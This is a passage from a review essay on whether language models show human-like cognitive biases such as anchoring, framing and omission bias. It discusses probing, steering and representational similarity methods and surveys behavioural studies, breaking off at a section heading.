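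A low cosine can also mislead when the directions are estimated imprecisely. The cross-modal study split its prompt pairs into random halves and computed each direction separately from each half. The two estimates usually had a cosine of at least 0.91, but for some image directions it was between 0.45 and 0.84. If two halves of the anchoring prompts agree at only 0.45, a cosine of 0.2 with the instructed direction is quite high by comparison.

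The similarity between directions also doesn't always predict what steering with them does. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models misleading cues, such as a Stanford professor's supposed support for a wrong answer, and steered them towards mentioning the cue in their reasoning. In the largest model, the directions for three of the four cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other. But a direction from one dataset worked on other datasets without aligning with their directions. In a second model, directions from different datasets were moderately aligned, yet steering mostly had no effect. A test of prediction 1 should therefore also check whether steering with the instructed direction changes triggered bias.

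### Removing the direction

Prediction 2 compares directions of equal size, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. The sycophancy direction then had a larger average effect than any of the 320 random directions or the 320 directions from the eight main dimensions. Four of the 320 label-swapped directions had a larger average effect than the sycophancy direction, so it failed the strict threshold that the researchers had set beforehand. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the sycophancy direction, so they were nearly the same intervention.

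The accuracy condition matters because a damaged model can look unbiased. If removing a direction makes the model answer 50% to every budget question, its bias score is zero.

If the bias survives removal of the direction, that wouldn't by itself refute the prediction, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. Suppose a model stores the same value y twice, as the hidden state (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new probe can read y from the second number, and so can the rest of the model. Jiang removed the direction in small models trained on tasks such as counting nested brackets, and found that new probes recovered the original accuracy. In one case, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal.

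His remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear probe performs better than chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. Some of the representations had looked inactive when he removed only one direction. A study of anchoring could use the same procedure, and only a bias that remained afterwards would be strong evidence against prediction 2. Even then, the procedure could miss information encoded nonlinearly.

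### What probes and similarity scores miss

All of these tests depend on probes or averages measuring what they are meant to measure. A probe learns from examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden states contain. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task that gave each word a random part of speech, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang's measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

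A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could memorise much more of the control task. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity.

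When probing for a bias, the random labels should preserve any shortcut the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Success partly depended on the state's position in the chain, so one of the controls shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The probes trained on real labels still did better, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An anchoring study could likewise shuffle labels only among prompts with the same format and the same anchor.

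*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The hidden state can also contribute, because if it clearly identifies the word "dog", any label for "dog" is easy to learn. One probe in the paper reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

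Another useful check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result with BERT, a language model. Even when BERT's weights were set at random, a probe could predict to some extent whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. If a probe detects "anchoring" equally well in an untrained network, it is probably detecting the words of the prompt.

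Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without matching their hidden states directly. Researchers record each system's responses to the same set of items, compute how similar its responses are for each pair of items, and correlate the two resulting tables of similarities. In principle, one table could come from a model and the other from a person's brain.

Two systems can get a high similarity score even if they work differently. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems that transformed their inputs by quite different functions. The similarity tables of the same two systems were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, but the correlation was low for dogs and aeroplanes. The birds and bicycles happened to be arranged so that both functions gave similar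 results. The same could happen with questions that test for bias. Two framing problems about a disease share many words, so people and models could both treat them as similar without sharing any bias.

Low similarity scores can also be misleading, because two systems can do the same job with equally good codes and still get different similarity tables. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that encode an angle. Rotating the angles the neurons respond to loses no information, but it can change the similarity between some pairs of items from 0 to 0.5.

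A signal's strength is also a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to output an easy feature of its input and a hard one. It got both right on new inputs, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%. In a similarity analysis, networks trained on both features looked much like networks trained only on the easy one, and networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other.

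In a budget question, the presence of the number 87 is probably an easy feature, and its pull on the estimate may be a hard one. A direction or similarity score could then mostly reflect the number's presence. Interventions help, but Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually intervene on features that these same methods have already found. A successful intervention shows that one feature matters, but another may matter too. This makes the bottom row of the table, where the predicted structure is absent, harder to establish than the top row.

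### When a test fails

A test of the representational analogy also depends on the assumptions that the probe is suitable, that the researchers looked at the right layer, and that the model encodes the bias linearly. A failed test shows only that the analogy or at least one of these assumptions is false, so a defender of the analogy can always blame an assumption. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

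A defender of the analogy will sometimes be right that a model uses information a probe failed to find. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can in principle use information that no simple probe can read. They add that the method is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learning systems tend towards simpler formats.

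Dropping the assumption of linearity doesn't solve the problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match a network's hidden states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they achieved a perfect match with language models whose weights were still random. If the analogy allowed unlimited nonlinear matching, it would therefore pass every such test, even on models that had learned nothing.

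Failing to detect the predicted structure is stronger evidence against the analogy when the test is more likely to be sound. Suppose a sound test gives a positive result 90% of the time when the structure exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't, while a faulty test gives a positive result 10% of the time in either case. If there is a 50% chance that the test is sound, the probability of a negative result is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 when the structure exists and 0.9 when it doesn't, so a negative result divides the odds on the analogy by 1.8. If there is a 95% chance that the test is sound, the two probabilities are 0.14 and 0.9, and a negative result divides the odds by about 6.4.

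Researchers can make a failed test more trustworthy by running the same kind of test on something the model certainly represents. Otherwise, the failure may only mean that nothing could have passed. After their sycophancy test, Luo and colleagues tested a direction that made models continue English text in French, and it passed all their criteria in both models they tried. They also found that with the 100 comparison directions they had first planned to use, no result could have met their threshold of 0.01, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value was about 0.03.

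The other safeguard is to specify the prompts, the layer, the type of probe and the comparison directions before seeing the results, along with the value below which the prediction will count as false. It is especially tempting to choose the layer afterwards, but in a model with 80 layers, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will succeed by chance in four of them on average. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing on another. They may need separate layers for reading a property and for intervening on it, since Jiang found that the layer where a property was easiest to read was not the one where removing it did the most damage.

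Fixing these choices doesn't prove that they were right. After a failure, the model may still encode anchoring nonlinearly. But the linear version of the analogy has failed, and the nonlinear version is a new hypothesis that needs its own limits and new prompts. Luo and colleagues followed this rule. When their later analysis of cosines gave them reason to doubt one of their comparisons, they reported the doubt and kept the negative verdict.

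### What is missing on the human side

Nobody can compute the cosine between a model's anchoring direction and a person's. Researchers can read a model's hidden states exactly, at every token and layer. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, a kind of brain scan, measures changes in blood oxygen that peak about six seconds after neurons become more active, as *Representational structure or task structure?* explains. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, which compares brain recordings with an artificial network, calls such measurement spaces "incommensurate" and compares only their similarity tables, an approach that has all the problems of similarity scores. Researchers also can't subtract an anchoring direction from a person's brain activity and ask for the estimate again, as they can with a model through steering.

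The comparison therefore has to be between functional roles: what produces a state, how the state affects the answer, and what strengthens or blocks it. Millière and Rathkopf use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. They recommend comparing people and models on only the first two. On this view, a pattern of brain activity and a model's hidden state could play the same role in anchoring without any geometrical resemblance.

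Psychologists have to infer from behaviour how an anchor affects human judgement, and their theories of anchoring predict different internal processes in a model. If people start from the anchor and adjust, a model given an anchor of 87% should form an early estimate near 87% and reduce it in later steps. If the anchor instead brings to mind facts that fit it, the model should first encode reasons for a large budget, and its estimate should be high from the start.

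## Giving people and models the same tests

Lampinen and colleagues made one of the earliest and most thorough comparisons of people's and models' answers. They wrote new items for three kinds of logic problem and gave them to both human participants and models. The version of their paper published in 2024 covers five models: Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three members of Google's PaLM 2 family.

In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" by choosing between a logical ending (seas are smaller than puddles) and a believable one (seas are bigger than puddles). Both did well, and believability had no detectable effect on either group's accuracy. In the second task, they judged whether syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, were valid. People and all five models showed the content effect on this task, mostly because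 they tended to accept any argument with a believable conclusion. People and three of the models followed the logic more closely when the conclusion was unbelievable, while Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 showed no such difference.

The third task was the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that people find much easier when the rule is realistic. For example, if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda, the age 25 and the age 16, the correct cards to check are the beer and the 16. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and all five models did better with realistic rules, though the difference was only marginally significant in two of the models. The models were generally more accurate than the people, who did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15% of the people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only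 on realistic rules.

But people and models made different mistakes. On the rule about aces and twos, people's usual error was again to choose both cards the rule mentions, but they also quite often chose the ace and the king, or the two and the seven. Models made these errors less often, but they were more likely to choose the king, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. This difference partly depends on how researchers score the answers. Lampinen and colleagues corrected each answer's probability for how likely the model was to produce it anyway, and without that correction the models' errors sometimes looked more human.

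They also compared people's response times with the models' confidence, measured as the gap in probability between a model's two most likely answers. In the first two tasks, models tended to be more confident on problems that people answered faster, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and type of content. They found no such link in the Wason task. The links they did find are weak. Converting the reported test statistics into correlations, which is only approximate for this kind of analysis, gives about −0.13 for the sentences and −0.11 for the syllogisms.

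### Intuitive errors that came and went

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one version, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs $0.20, but the answer that first comes to mind is $0.40. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave 150 new puzzles of this kind to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They also gave a few of the puzzles to each of 500 people.

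| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models hardly ever made the intuitive error, but only because most of their answers made no sense. Their few correct answers were mostly accidents. For example, one type of puzzle asks how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and a model can solve it by repeating the most frequent number. The larger GPT-3 models made the intuitive error more often than people did, but the error almost disappeared in their successors. These models are now several generations old, but they show that one model can have a stronger bias than people do while its successor has almost none.

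ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, so Hagendorff and colleagues checked whether that explained the change. When they told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, it still solved 88% of the puzzles, and intuitive errors rose only to 10%. They then told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra. Its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, while other errors rose from 15% to 43%. Other errors therefore replaced more than half of the human-like errors that disappeared. A study that counted only intuitive answers would have shown a clear improvement.

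### Two large surveys

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and gave positive scores to shifts in the human direction. The average was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They report finding all 30 biases in at least some models. However, eleven of the 30 averages were within 0.1 of zero, and two were strongly negative. People tend to stick with existing arrangements (status quo bias), but the models tended to choose change, averaging −0.42. They averaged −0.69 for the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. This was the largest average in either direction.

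An average near zero can also hide large differences between models. For conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little given new evidence, the average was 0.03, but scores ranged from −0.44 in Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.60 in Phi-3.5. The overall average across all biases and models was 0.13, or 0.36 when Malberg and colleagues ignored the signs and averaged only the size of each shift. A program that picked answers at random scored 0.00 on the first measure and 0.54 on the second, because its two answers to a pair of questions often differed a lot, but in no consistent direction. Large shifts are therefore weak evidence of bias unless their direction is also consistent. A low score isn't necessarily a good sign either. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, averaged only 0.03 but failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

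Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, covered fewer biases but more models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates for eight biases, filled in the details automatically, and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters.

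Knipper and colleagues labelled one or more answers to each question as biased. These percentages show how often a model gave those answers, not how much its answers shifted between two versions of a question. A model that guessed would give biased answers fairly often, so the highest rates may reflect confusion as much as bias.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one scenario, the model had to say whether Benjamin, who has tattoos and wears a baggy designer shirt, or the formally dressed James was more likely to be a photographer. "It could be either" was scored as the unbiased answer. But clothes are some evidence of what people do for a living, and the question was only about likelihood. The scenario tests for representativeness bias, the tendency to judge likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype. Models gave more biased answers on tests of this bias than on almost any other,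 but some of those answers may have been reasonable guesses.

Adding detail to the prompts reduced some biases but not others. In the availability scenarios, such as deciding whether to fly after hearing about a plane crash, biased answers fell from 27.8% with the barest prompts to 12.9% with fuller ones. For overattribution, the tendency to blame someone's character rather than their circumstances, biased answers rose from 33.3% to 41.5% once the prompts gave basic context.

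Neither survey tested people. Both took the direction of each human bias from earlier research, so they can show whether a model's answers lean the way people's usually do, but not whether the lean is as strong or appears on the same questions.

### Errors that people don't make

Each problem in the classic experiments had a typical human mistake, so we can check whether a model that gets the problem wrong makes the same one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve such problems, ten times each. They sorted the wrong answers into those that matched the bias psychologists had studied and those that didn't. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like errors, in 21.7% of its answers, but twice as many of its answers were wrong in some other way. GPT-4 made human-like errors in 4.2% of its answers and other errors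 in 15%. Across all seven models, only about a fifth of the wrong answers were human-like.

Many of the other answers were illogical. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. The smallest Llama 2 model wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that switching made no difference. Models also gave different answers to the same problem across runs. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. Still, the result shows why low accuracy on a test of human bias isn't evidence of a human bias.

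In surveys, people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models instead leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing a neutral choice between options A and B with a yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

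The same lean appears in moral choices, alongside omission bias, the human tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested people, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for this bias. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the first study had 285 American participants and 13 dilemmas, including whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to expose wrongdoing at work. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. On nine further problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than the people.

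A second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Or, in the other wording, do you stay on the call rather than help? Answering "no" to both questions is contradictory, but models tended to do so. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), states that most models had this bias and that people did not. A third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

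Models therefore show omission bias in the same direction as people, but more strongly, while the behavioural analogy fails for their lean towards "no". Both biases can occur in the same answer, so a researcher who asked each question in only one way could mistake a model's lean towards the word "no" for a moral preference.

### Causes that compete

People also make characteristic mistakes about events with more than one possible cause. Suppose a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and neither affects the chance of the other. If the car won't start, finding that the battery is flat should make an empty tank seem less likely. Psychologists call this adjustment explaining away, and people do too little of it. People also often let what they know about one cause change their estimate of the other before they know whether the car starts. This error is called a Markov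 violation.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models eleven questions of this kind, which 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. They measured explaining away as

EA = P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the causes and E is the effect. A higher value means more explaining away. The students' answers gave about 0.1, and most models scored well above that. Most models also committed almost no Markov violations, although a minority did so as people do. Yet the rank correlation between a model's judgements and the students' reached about 0.85. Models and people agreed, for instance, that an effect becomes more likely as more of its causes are present. A high correlation across a whole test is therefore compatible with the absence of the very biases that the test is known for.

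The students may not have been reasoning badly about explaining away. The questions didn't say whether there might be other causes, and the students' answers suggest that they gave more weight to unmentioned ones. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If either one always stops the car and nothing else does, EA is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If each cause stops the car only 60% of the time, and something unmentioned does so 30% of the time, EA is only about 0.15, which is close to the students' figure. Dettki and colleagues accept that this ambiguity could explain part of the gap between people and models. It wouldn't justify the Markov violations, because the instructions described the causes as independent.

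Irrelevant text made some models look more human. When Dettki and colleagues added unrelated sentences to the questions, many models did less explaining away and committed more Markov violations. Asking for a chain of thought largely restored the explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers changed little across conditions. Nobody gave people the questions with the added text, so we don't know whether distraction would affect them in the same way.

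### Which biases remain in newer models

Models trained to reason at length before answering are less prone to some biases. In the survey by Knipper and colleagues, o4-mini gave biased answers to 5.9% of the questions on framing but 28.1% of those on representativeness. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers to 18.2% of the framing questions, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The difference was much smaller for anchoring, at 22.4% compared with 27.7%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did no better overall than an ordinary Llama of that size. Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly with framing.

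The evidence on the models of 2026 is strongest for omission bias. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of moral dilemmas for *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to intervene. Someone who thinks the deer should die ought to answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live ought to give the opposite answers. Answering "no" both times counts as omission bias, and "yes" both times as action bias.

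| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Omission bias therefore persists in recent models, but it isn't universal, as Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o erred slightly more often towards action. The rates would also be lower on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer a larger pool of dilemmas from the standpoint of each of five moral philosophies, and kept those on which the answers conflicted. Five models showed omission bias at an average rate of 16.6% on the selected dilemmas, but 7.5% on a random sample from the whole pool.

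In Lee and colleagues' design, the passive choice is "no" in both versions, so a model that simply leans towards "no" would appear to have an omission bias. Cheung and colleagues could distinguish that leaning from omission bias because some of their questions made "yes" the passive answer. Lee and colleagues also had no human group, so their figures don't show whether recent models are still more biased than people.

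Lee and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps. Asking eight models to think step by step cut average omission bias from 30.0% to 14.0% but raised action bias from 6.2% to 14.3%, so about half of the improvement was a shift to the opposite bias. They also tried a method psychologists have used to correct human judgement, in which people argue against their first answer before settling on a final one. In the models, this raised average omission bias to 40.4%. They suggest that a model already committed to inaction may go on to justify it. The method may affect people and models differently, but a fair comparison would have to try it on people facing the same dilemmas.

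### Memorised questions and altered wording

A model will look unbiased if it has memorised the correct answer to a famous problem, and human if it has memorised the usual mistake. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used the original problems or published variants, so memorisation could have affected their results in either direction. They cite Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on some psychology tasks, but could do much worse after small changes to the wording. A likely reason is that GPT-3 had seen the tasks in training.

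Writing new questions solves only part of the problem, because the puzzle about the potato and the camera still has the same structure as a well-known one about a bat and a ball. When Hagendorff and colleagues put just two solved jacket puzzles in the prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% correct on puzzles of that type, but it could get them right by repeating the stated time. Later models no longer make these intuitive errors, which might mean that they reason better in general or only that they have learned to recognise this kind of puzzle.

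Wording is a problem even when the questions are new. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements could change when the two options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements therefore don't stand. The same problem affects any bias score that rests on a single format. If changing the labels moves a model's answers as much as the trigger does, researchers can't attribute the shift to the trigger until they have averaged over several formats. As a precaution, Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half of their tests.

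### The same average, opposite patterns

Even a well-controlled study can mislead if it reports only averages. Suppose researchers test anchoring with four questions and get these invented bias scores:

| Question | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Population of a distant city | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Height of a waterfall | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Price of a cup of coffee | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Time needed to iron a shirt | 0.0 | 0.5 |
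| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The two columns have the same average, but their correlation is −1. The anchor affects people most on facts they have never learned and the model most on matters of everyday experience, so someone who used the model to predict which questions would mislead people would be wrong on every question.

Opposite patterns wouldn't refute a shared mechanism either, because people and the model may be uncertain about different questions. Researchers could check this by first asking each question without an anchor and measuring how much people's estimates vary and how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

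Lampinen and colleagues reported results question by question, which few studies do. Even among problems of the same type, models were more likely to get a problem right if people tended to get it right. The test statistics correspond to correlations of roughly 0.12 for the sentences and 0.26 for the syllogisms. The similarity between people and models therefore extends beyond their average scores, but most of the variation between problems is not shared.

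The same average can also mean different things for a group of people and for a single model. In the disease problem, no student saw both wordings, so the study compared groups of students. Hagendorff et al., Malberg et al. and Dettki et al. all set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero, so a model gives nearly the same answer every time. On a question with two options, it either reverses its choice when the wording changes or it doesn't. A score of 0.25 could therefore mean that the model reverses its choice on a quarter of the questions, while the same score in people could mean that a quarter of them reverse on every question.

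## Telling a model to be biased

Telling a model to show a bias is convenient because it works for any bias that has a name, and researchers have used such instructions to look for biases in hidden states. But studying instructed bias can teach us about triggered bias only if the two depend on some of the same internal structure.

### Economists and shopkeepers

Social scientists increasingly simulate towns and markets by giving each of many models a person to play. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) tested whether assigning a model a persona also gives it the biases that such a person would be likely to have. They tested four models in three conditions: playing John Lin, a kindly pharmacy shopkeeper; playing the same man as a professor of economics; and playing no role. Some research suggests that training in economics makes people less susceptible to framing effects, so they expected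 a smaller effect in the economist than in the shopkeeper. They also expected the answers given with no role to be closer to the shopkeeper's than to the economist's, since most people aren't economists.

The test was a variant of the disease problem without the gamble. Each prompt paired two programmes with the same outcome, one described as saving 200 of 600 people and the other as resulting in 400 deaths. The models answered on a five-point scale, and the overall score ran from −2 (full preference for the deaths wording) to +2 (full preference for the lives-saved wording). Each model gave 150 answers in each role.

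Only GPT-4o mini met both expectations. Mistral 7B answered much the same way in all three roles. In DeepSeek-v3, the economist was more susceptible to framing than the shopkeeper. In Gemma2 9B, the economist's answers were closer to the model's answers without a role than to the shopkeeper's.

The side-by-side format makes these scores hard to compare with the human results. It lets a model subtract 200 from 600 and find that the programmes are equivalent, a comparison that participants in the original experiment had no chance to make. A preference for the first programme could also be reasonable if "will save 200" means at least 200. The pilot still shows that a job description is an unreliable way to give a model a bias.

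### Three ways to set a bias level

Liu and colleagues therefore built a toolkit that measures a model's bias on classic experiments and adjusts the model until it reaches a chosen level. Their index gives the most biased of five options 4 points and the least biased 0, and weights the points by the model's probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, from most to least biased, the index is 2.95. The toolkit can change the index in three places:

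- **The prompt.** The model receives an instruction to pretend that it has, say, authority bias at 60%, where 0% means never trusting authority figures and 100% means always trusting them.
- **The hidden states.** The researchers record hidden states under an instruction to pretend to have the bias, under no instruction, and under an instruction to pretend not to have it. They subtract neighbouring conditions and find the main line along which the differences vary, which gives a direction v. They then steer the model with v at an adjustable strength. A second version scales the addition by how much the hidden state already overlaps with v.
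- **The weights.** The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, subtract the second set of weights from the first, and add a multiple of the difference to the original model.

On open models, the prompt method covered the widest range, averaging 2.57 points, compared with 1.84 to 2.10 for the other methods. It was also the most erratic, with the index changing by an average of 0.18 from one setting to the next, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the others. Settings that Liu and colleagues calibrated on an insurance question kept almost the same order on the disease problem, with rank correlations above 0.96, so the interventions affect more than a single question.

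It is less clear what they affect. In one authority experiment, the model reads that an expert believes the Earth is flat and rates how much it agrees. Every prompt names an authority, so the index doesn't measure the difference between answers with and without one. A direction that made the model agree with any claim would also raise the index. In the second authority experiment, the model plays someone like a prison guard and chooses how strictly to enforce the rules. General agreement can't easily explain that result, but a greater willingness to play the assigned role could.

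Liu and colleagues accept this. They write that a higher authority score may reflect a stronger commitment to the role, more deference to explicit instructions, or something else the model has learned. They also warn that matching human behaviour doesn't imply that a model's internal representations contain the human bias.

They also found that models with safety training often refuse when a prompt tells them always to trust authority figures, so simply comparing a model with and without such a prompt can produce a direction for refusal. To reduce this problem, they compared the unprompted model with the same model pretending to be biased and pretending to be unbiased, though both comparisons still involve an instruction to pretend.

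### Borrowed identities and moods

A persona can have unintended effects. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that models playing a physically disabled person made stereotyped assumptions on 96% of the reasoning datasets tested, and scored 33% lower on average than when they played an able-bodied person. The models were told to adopt a persona, not to reason worse, so this effect resembles a triggered bias more than most instructed biases do.

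Personas also complicate research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information in a way that leads to a desired conclusion. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dash and colleagues (2025) in which personas with traits such as a political affiliation biased models in ways similar to motivated reasoning. The paper tests ten models, without any persona, on four political experiments that originally had 8,558 participants in total.

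The models didn't follow the human pattern. Of the 22 rank correlations between a model's average answers and people's, three were significantly positive, and the highest was 0.53. Some correlations are missing because models often gave no opinion, and Claude 4.5 Haiku answered too rarely to be compared on any of the four experiments.

These models may not have had a motive to begin with. One of the experiments told people that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, but a model without a party has no affiliation to justify. A persona gives the model a party, but a model playing a committed partisan may reach partisan conclusions because it has learned how partisans answer, without having a motive to reach them. In the experiment on support for fracking and carbon nanotubes, Pate and colleagues added demographic details for some models and report that this didn't change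 their conclusions.

Studies of mood face a similar problem, and one of the earliest shows why the control condition matters. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short texts about something that made them anxious. They put these texts before questions that invite stereotyped answers, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone to book an Uber. For the control texts, the models described a fact they knew.

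Both anxious and neutral texts increased stereotyped answers. In a regression that also included each text's score on an anxiety questionnaire, anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and neutral texts by about 2.0, compared with no text (coefficients of 0.62 and 0.71). Higher anxiety scores were associated with only slightly more bias beyond that, so most of the increase came from having any text before the question. Without the neutral texts, Coda-Forno and colleagues would have attributed the whole increase to anxiety.

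A single emotional word can also shift a model's moral judgments. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to short descriptions of everyday conduct. In one, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated each action's acceptability from 1 to 7. Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, by up to 1.21 and 1.15 points respectively in Qwen-3-8B. The effects were much smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. On a second dataset, the added emotions reversed the models' ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases.

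The models gave the narrator's emotions more weight than human raters did, whose judgements showed no systematic shift. Those emotions may still be relevant to a moral judgement. Remorse, for instance, raised acceptability despite being a negative emotion, perhaps because it reflects well on the narrator. The theory behind the experiment also concerns people who use their own mood as evidence when judging, whereas here the mood belonged to the narrator.

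*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) tested models on a gambling task in which players learn from wins and losses which choices pay off. Before the task, the models read scenes that conveyed an emotion without naming it. Unlike in people, the emotion had no significant effect on average, although anger made some models less sensitive to the penalties for bad choices.

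### Fear by prompt, fear by steering

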